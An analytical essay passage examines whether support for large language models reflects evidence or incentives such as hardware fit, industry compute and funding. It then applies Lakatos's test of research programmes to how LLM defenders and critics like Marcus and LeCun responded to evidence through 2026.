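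Such judgements have changed slowly in LEAP. Its panellists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, while superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey closed four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so these ratings don't reflect it.

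## Do money, hardware and careers explain the support?

Experts can also misjudge a technology because their work depends on it. Many AI researchers work for companies that sell LLMs, and many others need those companies' money, computers or models. If this is why they back LLMs, their support is weak evidence that LLMs deserve it.

### Ideas that suit the chips

A research idea can win because it suits existing computers, even if a rival idea is better. Sara Hooker, then at Google, named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020).

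Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the late 1980s but took decades longer to see their promise, largely because ordinary processors work through instructions one after another, while a neural network needs vast numbers of multiplications that could all happen at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

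Chipmakers now design chips for neural networks, which makes other ideas harder to test. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It is profitable only if customers need it for more than three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already sell. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips.

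Hardware less clearly explains LLMs' lead over *other neural networks*. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for transformers, the network design behind most LLMs, could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. But diffusion models for images run on the same chips and have flourished. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted about 2,100 diffusion papers at five leading conferences in 2025, compared with almost none before 2021. LeCun's JEPAs also train on graphics chips. Sutton's agents may be at more of a disadvantage, because they would learn from one experience at a time, and graphics chips work best on large batches.

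Researchers can influence chip design too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for promising chips before the chips are widely available, which would also help create a market for that hardware.

Large language models also have a real advantage in suiting the available chips. A company that wants results within five years should prefer a method it can run now to one that needs a chip nobody has built. The hardware lottery therefore gives some support to prioritizing language models in the short run, but it undermines the assumption that rival methods failed because they were bad ideas.

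### Who has the computers and the staff?

Companies dominated AI research before LLMs did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the change, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI PhDs recruited by industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
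| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

In 2021, industry's image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Academic demand for graphics chips from Canada's national computing service has grown 25-fold since 2013, and the service could meet only a fifth of it in recent years.

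This shortage can push academics towards LLMs, because studying a model that a company has released is much cheaper than building a new kind of system, but it can also push them away. Ahmed said that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they could not match industry's computing power and engineers, and that academics could not build models like GPT-4 (Financial Times report, reposted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*). Being shut out may be one reason 72% of language researchers complained in 2022 that their field focused too much on scale.

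Publishing rewards scale as well. According to *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), reviewers ask for large experiments that most university laboratories can't afford, which makes those laboratories depend on companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as others. (Some of that difference may simply reflect better-equipped research.)

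Company managers have their own reasons to favour scale. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) points out that proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new training technique, and that buying more computing fits easily into quarterly plans. This would explain why a company might try a larger training run before a new technique, even if its researchers thought both equally promising.

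### How much research is about LLMs?

At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and to 3,720, or 19% of all papers, in 2025. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts and had an LLM classify the results. Their paper, *LLLMs*, reports much higher shares, with LLM papers reaching almost 80% of those at leading language-research conferences and roughly 30% of AI preprints.

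The keyword count is probably too low. It put only 447 of the 4,547 papers (about 10%) at ACL 2025, the main language conference, under "large language models", which is hard to reconcile with a share near 80%. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 16,193 such papers at 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024.

Careers shifted too. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) analysed 63,000 papers on language processing and found that, after LLMs took off, established language researchers published 8.6 percentage points more of their work at general machine-learning conferences and correspondingly less at their own field's.

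Writing one of these papers doesn't imply support for LLMs, though, since someone who wants to prove that LLMs can't reason also has to write about them. Kostikova and colleagues found that by early 2025 over 30% of LLM papers discussed the models' limitations, most often in reasoning, and that such papers were increasing faster than LLM research as a whole.

The timing of the surge doesn't show why researchers moved to LLMs either. The surge began just after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. ChatGPT was the best evidence so far that LLMs were useful, but it also set off a rush of investment, so researchers would have moved then whether the evidence or the money motivated them.

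### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Mollick (2006) describes how chipmakers turned such predictions into production goals, so the industry's progress seemed to confirm the law. Industry roadmaps based on it also helped companies, investors and governments plan together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A former chairman of the chipmaker TSMC preferred the term "shared optimism", according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*.

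Scaling laws now play a similar role in AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers and investors use them to guide major investment decisions. A laboratory that can predict an improvement can raise money for a larger data centre. Its orders encourage chipmakers to expand, and students learn the skills laboratories are hiring for, both of which make the next model easier to build.

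But the two kinds of law differ in what belief can change. Moore's law forecasts how fast an industry will advance, so people can make it true by working harder. A scaling law predicts how far loss will fall with a given amount of computing. Investors' confidence affects how soon a laboratory gets ten times as much computing, but not how much a given training method gains from it. (Confidence can also pay for the search for better methods, which does change the curve.)

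Physical limits constrained even Moore's law. Moore's 1975 forecast relied on a new type of memory chip that was expected to pack components almost as tightly as practical. The chip proved too sensitive to natural background radiation, and the industry fit fewer components on a chip than he had predicted.

Customers can also break the cycle. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that investors would have abandoned Moore's law if clever software had not kept giving people reasons to buy faster computers. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 because it believed in scale, but that belief was not enough to keep the model on sale.

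Self-fulfilling expectations make it hard to compare LLMs with other approaches. If an alternative has had a thousandth of the funding and performs worse, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to funding. This weakens the evidence that LLMs deserve priority over other approaches much more than the evidence that LLMs are improving.

### Hooker's case against scale

Hooker later argued that the field was spending too much on larger models. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker's 2024 essay had made the same comparisons and plotted two years of scores from a public leaderboard. The plot showed a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scoring below the best model under that size.

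Hooker credits techniques that add little to training compute, such as learning from a stronger model's output and reasoning step by step. The later essay also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that future gains will come from inference compute, adaptable synthetic data and better ways for people to work with AI.

Small models have beaten larger ones, but these comparisons pit new methods against old ones. Llama 3 came out after Falcon and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the $6ND$ estimate of training operations, the small Llama 3 model took about a fifth as much computing as Falcon, although it has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The leaderboard comparison also matches the best small model against every large one, including bad ones. Within the Llama 3 family, whose models share a training recipe,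 the larger ones did better.

Hooker is right that parameter count is a poor guide to ability and that better methods can beat simply adding computing power. Progress in 2026 fits this, since many Claude models needed far less computing than outsiders had assumed. But many of the best new methods work better at larger scale, so a lab that finds one has more reason to build a big model.

### The bills

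Sam Altman has described OpenAI's founders as having an almost "religious" level of belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes this, along with a 2025 post in which Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If $R$ stands for resources, which grow by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years

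$$\text{intelligence} \approx \log\left(R_0\, g^{\,t}\right) = \log R_0 + t \log g$$

Under this rule, steady progress requires exponential growth in resources, and progress stops if they stop growing. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A tenfold increase now takes two and a half years, up from 15 months. Better algorithms can make up the difference, but a laboratory that relied on chips alone would improve about half as fast as before.

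Growth on this scale is extremely expensive. MacKenzie cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Revenue grew by 47% from the previous quarter, which would make it nearly five times as large in a year if that rate continued, but growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before.

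In June 2026, LeCun said that AI companies were losing money and that investors were paying for most people's use of AI, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). He predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless laboratories raised prices or cut costs. SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, had just reported a quarterly operating loss of $2.5 billion.

Anthropic's results fit this description less well. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, when its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. The greater danger is that it has committed to buying computing capacity for customers it doesn't have yet.

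We would learn little about the technology from a financial crash. Investors lost fortunes when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, but the internet kept growing. LLMs could likewise keep improving while earning too little to repay what companies borrowed. A crash would slow progress by cutting the supply of new chips. That would weaken the claim that progress will continue, but it wouldn't show that the models had reached a technical limit.

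### Does the explanation hold up?

Some important supporters believed in scale when it was bad for their careers. MacKenzie recounts that neural networks were marginal for decades and were fiercely criticised by leading figures such as Marvin Minsky. Geoffrey Hinton kept working on them and later concluded that the early ones had mainly been too small. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics chips in a bedroom. It made 40% fewer errors than the best conventional rival.

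The independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people also scoffed at GPT-3 in 2020, because they thought it wasteful to train a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI already had $1 billion from Microsoft, so its staff had a stake in the result, but most of the money and prestige came later. These stories show that incentives can't explain where the belief started. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of people who adopted it after 2022. We also seldom hear about stubborn researchers whose unpopular ideas failed.

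LLMs have also had defenders with little to gain. When insiders began to say in late 2024 that model scaling was finished, Princeton computer scientists best known for attacking AI hype argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that this was premature.

Critics have interests of their own. LeCun's start-up has raised $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Hooker used to run Cohere Labs, which made Aya 23, one of the small models in her comparison, and has since co-founded a start-up, according to *Bigger models will no longer be performant*. Academics who can't afford huge training runs gain status if cleverness matters more than computing power. Hooker comes close to admitting this in a line quoted by Dubach (2026) in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, where she welcomes less reliable gains from compute because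 they make computer scientists' work "interesting again". Even the Brookings article on industry's influence comes from an MIT group that receives grants from Microsoft and IBM.

A person's interest in LLMs' success makes their opinion weaker evidence, but doesn't make it false. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's employees would praise LLMs 95% of the time if LLMs were the best route, and 80% of the time if they were not. For a listener who starts out undecided, an employee's praise raises the probability that LLMs are the best route from 50% to only 54%. If an outsider would praise them 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the outsider's praise would raise it to 73%. Evidence that anyone can check isn't weakened by the interests of the person who presents it. For example, anyone can rerun the Lean program's check of the November 2026 Riemann proof, so it doesn't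 matter that an Anthropic employee published it.

Companies' spending is also weaker evidence of conviction than it looks. MacKenzie suggests that laboratories may expect the winner to take nearly everything. If a company thinks that spending $100 billion buys a 10% chance of a business worth $2 trillion, the expected payoff is $200 billion, so the bet makes sense even though the company thinks it will probably lose. Huge budgets therefore show only that companies consider human-level AI from LLMs a serious possibility, which they may still think unlikely.

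Incentives explain the amount of LLM research better than they explain the belief that LLMs will improve. They are much of the reason a student picks an LLM topic or a manager approves a larger training run, but they can't explain the models' improvement.

### How to separate conviction from incentive

The most useful evidence would come from people whose incentives change while the technical evidence stays the same. Surveys could ask researchers the same questions before and after they move between universities and companies. If people become enthusiastic about LLMs only after joining a company, their job is probably influencing their opinion. If they were already enthusiastic, companies are attracting people who favor LLMs. Existing surveys can't distinguish these cases because they compare different people at one point in time.

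Researchers could also make anonymous forecasts and earn money for accuracy. If employees' private forecasts differed greatly from their public statements, that would suggest incentives influence what they say in public, especially if the gap was widest among those with the most company shares.

A public computing service that can meet only a fifth of demand could choose at random among equally good applications, then compare what the winners and losers work on two years later. If the winners moved towards LLMs and the losers away from them, access to computing would be influencing what researchers study.

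A funder could test the methods themselves by giving LLM teams and teams working on an alternative the same budget for several years, including money for chips and software suited to each approach. LLMs would start with a large advantage from earlier investment, so the funder should compare how fast each method improves as well as how well it performs at the end.

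## How have research communities responded to evidence against them?

A funded contest between LLMs and their rivals would take years. In the meantime, we can look at how both sides responded when events contradicted their claims. Nearly everyone adjusts a failed claim, and around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for telling a useful adjustment from an excuse.

### Lakatos's test

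Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they are willing to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out the logic. If $H$ is the core, $A$ the belt and $O$ a predicted observation, then

$$(H \text{ and } A) \Rightarrow O, \quad \text{not } O, \quad \text{therefore not } (H \text{ and } A)$$

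A failed prediction shows that something is wrong in the hypothesis or in the assumptions used to derive the prediction, but not which part. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, followers of Newton could keep the law of gravity and look for another body pulling on the planet.

Such a change is progressive if it leads to surprising new predictions and some of them come true. Newton's theory, for example, let Halley predict the return of a comet decades in advance. A prediction counts for more if rival programmes don't make it. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain failures after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and later explained why it had happened in Russia.

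Lakatos's test is better for judging a research programme's record than for deciding when to abandon it. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out that Lakatos gave no time scale for progress, and that the state of a programme becomes clear only in hindsight. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called the method "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to abandon a failing programme.

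LLMs are not a theory, either. Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that a type of model, such as deep learning, doesn't consist of hypotheses. But its supporters behave much as Lakatos described. When a network fails, they change its settings or say it needed more data or computing power. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which applies Lakatos's test to neural-network models of the mind, stresses how a programme develops over time as well as how it compares with its current rivals. For LLMs, it is fairest to test the predictions that particular people made.

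### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured programs built from explicit symbols and rules, published a book on its limits in 1969. The simplest such limit concerns XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, where the $w$'s are its connection strengths and $\theta$ is a threshold. To compute XOR, it would need

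$$\theta \ge 0, \quad w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The second and third conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$, so the fourth can't hold. Adding a unit that detects when both inputs are 1 solves the problem, but nobody yet had a good way to train networks with several adjustable layers.

Many people took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, and that researchers could have interpreted the evidence differently. For networks with more layers, the book offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement", as Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, had explained. The book also came late. Minsky and Papert's arguments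 had been circulating since the mid-1960s, and two of the three main neural-network groups had already moved to other work. Rosenblatt died in 1971. Papert later compared the standard history to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*

A few researchers carried on in less fashionable areas, such as models of memory. In 1986 a group in California showed that backpropagation, a method of working out how much each connection contributed to an error, could train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that nothing important had changed, but this time few people agreed.

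Critics who dismissed neural networks mistook a limit of one version of a method for a limit of its successors. People who took Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments as proof that LLMs can't reason made a similar mistake. But this history is also a reason to be patient with today's critics, because neural networks were out of favor for nearly two decades before they had much to show.

### Repairing one mistake at a time

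Symbolic AI had its own boom in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best known, XCON, worked out how to configure computers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, XCON's first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year. By 1989, however, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford.

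When an expert system made a mistake, an engineer traced it to particular rules and changed them after consulting the specialist. Each repair fixed a known failure but didn't show how well the system would handle the next unfamiliar case. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the problems that turned people against the technology, including unreliability at the edges of its knowledge, high maintenance costs and an inability to learn. The Yale professor Drew McDermott had warned in 1984 that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and much of the funding disappeared within a few years.

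Many researchers responded sensibly by looking for ways to learn knowledge from data instead of writing it by hand. Rule processing survived as a feature of ordinary database software. Others kept trying to write knowledge by hand. In the Cyc project, Doug Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge. He expected this to take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but that vision never came true.

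Scaling laws let LLM developers forecast the next system's performance before building it, which the builders of expert systems couldn't do. Reinforcement learning is a closer parallel to expert systems. If practice at existing tasks doesn't help models with new kinds of work, laboratories will have to build practice environments for each new kind of job, much as engineers once added rules to expert systems.

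### "There is no wall"

On 14 November 2024, the day after Bloomberg reported disappointing models at three laboratories, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". His post responded to the headlines but made no specific prediction. Satya Nadella gave a more useful reply a few days later. In the speech that Marcus quotes, Nadella welcomed scepticism about scaling laws and pointed to computing at answer time as the next thing to scale. If he was right, scores should have kept rising even though base models hardly improved. This prediction could have failed, but scores did keep rising.

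In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without long reasoning. Stanford's language-processing group called this "the final admission" that scaling up alone no longer worked, and Marcus agreed. OpenAI had given up its central claim if that claim was Nando de Freitas's "it's all about scale now", but not if it was the broader idea that general methods improve with more computing power. Reinforcement learning is consistent with that broader idea. Defenders didn't invent it to explain away the slowdown, since Sutton had named both search and learning as such methods in 2019, but it is much harder to refute than de Freitas's claim.

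After GPT-5's lukewarm reception in August 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had mishandled parts of the launch and that it had better models it lacked the computing capacity to offer. Outsiders couldn't check the claim about better models at the time, and it is the kind of excuse that Dotan and Milli describe. It was at least partly true, because an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. However, the losses OpenAI later published show that its customers didn't get a clearly better base model until 2026.

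### The engine of progress changes twice

Defenders of LLMs first credited pretraining with most of the progress, then reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and in 2026 pretraining again. Someone who always credits whichever method is improving can never be wrong, so it matters what they said before that method improved.

Todd did commit himself in March 2025, when he argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing at answer time, and the software that lets models act as agents. He says they have so far. This is a little generous about pretraining, where OpenAI's losses barely fell during the rest of 2025. Todd also estimated what the trend would mean for particular abilities by the end of 2026. By his own count, about three of those estimates were on track, and three or four were too low.

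Raschka responded to OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 by recalling that he "kept saying last year" that pretraining wasn't plateauing. He was right that pretraining could still produce gains, but his claim was wrong as a description of OpenAI's models in 2025. Defenders also don't deserve full credit for the sevenfold speed-up that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, because saying that pretraining will keep working is a much weaker claim than predicting that it will suddenly work better.

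Lorica reports a bolder prediction from Pachocki, that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Because he predicts only that this could happen, a 2027 without breakthroughs wouldn't refute him. A prediction that a model will reach a specific loss on a specific test set by a specific date would be a much better test.

### When the measure changes too

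The evidence that defenders cite has also changed, from loss in 2020 to benchmark scores, then to the length of tasks, and recently back to loss. Dotan and Milli give a reason to be wary of such changes, arguing that when a type of model becomes popular, researchers also start to judge models in conditions that suit it. After a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, the field paid more attention to tests with plentiful data and computing, where neural networks do best, and gave less weight to the fact that older methods can often do better with small data sets.

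Loss raises a different problem, because laboratories can choose when to reveal it. OpenAI kept its record private while it was flat, then published it, including the flat years, after nine months of rapid improvement. The company gave safety as its reason. But nobody outside the company could see the figures in 2024, when they would have helped critics most.

Task length is arguably a fairer test. METR, which isn't an AI developer, introduced the measure in March 2025, applied it to models going back to 2019 and projected the trend forward. Task length had been doubling every seven months, which implied a rise from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was clearly too low.

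Researchers may also replace a benchmark for the innocent reason that the best models have nearly solved it. Lorica notes that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Replacing a benchmark is much less suspicious if anyone can test the old models on the new measure.

### How the critics fared

In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, Marcus argued in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that benchmarks didn't capture real comprehension and that scaling laws might not hold forever. Altman mocked him as a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Yann LeCun joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either.

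When the bad news arrived in late 2024, Marcus said he had always known that scaling couldn't last forever. But a claim that something will end one day can't fail, so it deserves little credit when progress slows. Some claims by Marcus and LeCun were more specific:

| Critic | Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | However large a model is, text won't teach it that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong; chatbots could soon answer such questions |
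| LeCun, 2023 | Errors build up, so long answers are bound to fail | Wrong for reasoning models |
| Marcus, February 2025 | More computing at answer time will help with maths and code, but probably not with messier problems | Largely right about where measured gains came; few good tests of other work |
| Marcus, February 2025 | The industry should expect a major correction, "possibly soon" | No general crash yet |
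| Marcus | Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast about mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong by September 2026 |
| LeCun, 2025 | Scaling LLMs alone won't produce human-level AI | Still open; no deadline |

Critics have a poor record of predicting what LLMs would be unable to do, but a better one of predicting what companies would have to add. Marcus was right that the 2023 strategy of using bigger models and more data wouldn't be enough by itself. He was also right to doubt Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. His claim about maths and code held up well too, but supporters of reinforcement learning also expected the largest gains on problems whose answers a program can check. By Lakatos's standard, the claim therefore does little to favour his research programme over theirs.

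After OpenAI released mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards human-level AI, or might only combine Lean with artificial training data and have "no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate or how it had trained the model. The complaint is reasonable, and those details would help to decide between his two explanations. But he didn't say which explanation he expected to be true, so neither outcome could prove him wrong again.

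Six days later, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) cited price wars, a copyright ruling and the companies' possible liability for badly controlled agents as reasons to doubt their valuations. He had already warned in 2025 that many AI companies might never earn back their investments, so this wasn't a new position he had fallen back on. But it is a separate argument, and he could be right about it even if LLMs keep improving quickly.

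LeCun has changed his mind less than the 2022 exchange suggests. He was defending deep learning then and still does; he objects to relying on text and next-token prediction. His recent statements fit that view, but in some he concedes more than he seems to. In June 2026, Constantin reports, he said that xAI couldn't compete at the frontier with OpenAI and Anthropic because its founding team had left and Musk struggled to hire. He blamed xAI's trouble on staffing, not on its reliance on LLMs, and treated two LLM companies as the leaders.

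He replied to the Riemann proof by saying that AI still can't drive, which moved the discussion to a different ability. But his reply does suggest a clear test. If an LLM given a camera and controls learned to drive safely after a few dozen hours of practice, it would be very hard to argue that LLMs are a dead end.

### Leaving to build something else

Some doubters have started companies instead of continuing to argue. The funding figures below come from Transformer, except those for Safe Superintelligence, which come from press reports of its 2024 and 2025 funding rounds.

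| Company | Led by | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Not disclosed | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (chairman) | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
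| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | LLMs combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Today's dissenters have together raised about $6 billion, roughly a third of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. That is tiny compared with the spending on LLMs, but it is enough to keep the debate over LLMs open. Rosenblatt's side lost partly because it ran out of funders and colleagues, and today's dissenters have both.

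The sums show that investors think an alternative to large language models has some chance, though fashion may explain part of the investment. AMI Labs' own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

So far these companies have given outsiders little to test. AMI Labs has no plans for revenue, Ineffable Intelligence has no product, and Safe Superintelligence hasn't described its method. World Labs has been more open about its difficulties. It says interactive video generators, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is", because they lack a deeper understanding of physics. Lakatos would let young programmes like these continue without quick results, but these programmes aren't yet evidence against LLMs.

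Not all the founders expect LLMs to fail. Silver wrote that AI for language, video and code "will succeed in my absence", and that he wanted a place to pursue reinforcement learning fully. He is betting that learning from experience can go further, which could be true even if LLMs do very well.

### Hedging inside the laboratories

The large companies have hedged too. In early 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for huge models that simulate the world. Meta later hired the project's leader, Tim Brooks, for similar work. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new designs for AI models.

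Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might reach human-level AI "with some innovation". He puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. This is far less confident than "The Game is Over!" and expresses real doubt about the sufficiency claim, but it is still consistent with spending most of the budget on LLMs. The forecast is hard to score because Hassabis gave no date and the odds are even. It would be more useful if he named the missing ideas.

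Some researchers are combining the approaches. Cao wants to connect LLMs to symbolic procedures, and LLMs that write proofs for Lean to check already work much like this. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, suggests that an LLM working as a researcher could invent a way for AI to keep learning after release. He doesn't expect this soon, because the LLM would have to think outside the approach that produced it, but others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If an LLM did design its own successor, both sides could claim to have been right, Marcus because new ideas had been necessary all along and the laboratories because LLMs had been the quickest way to find them.
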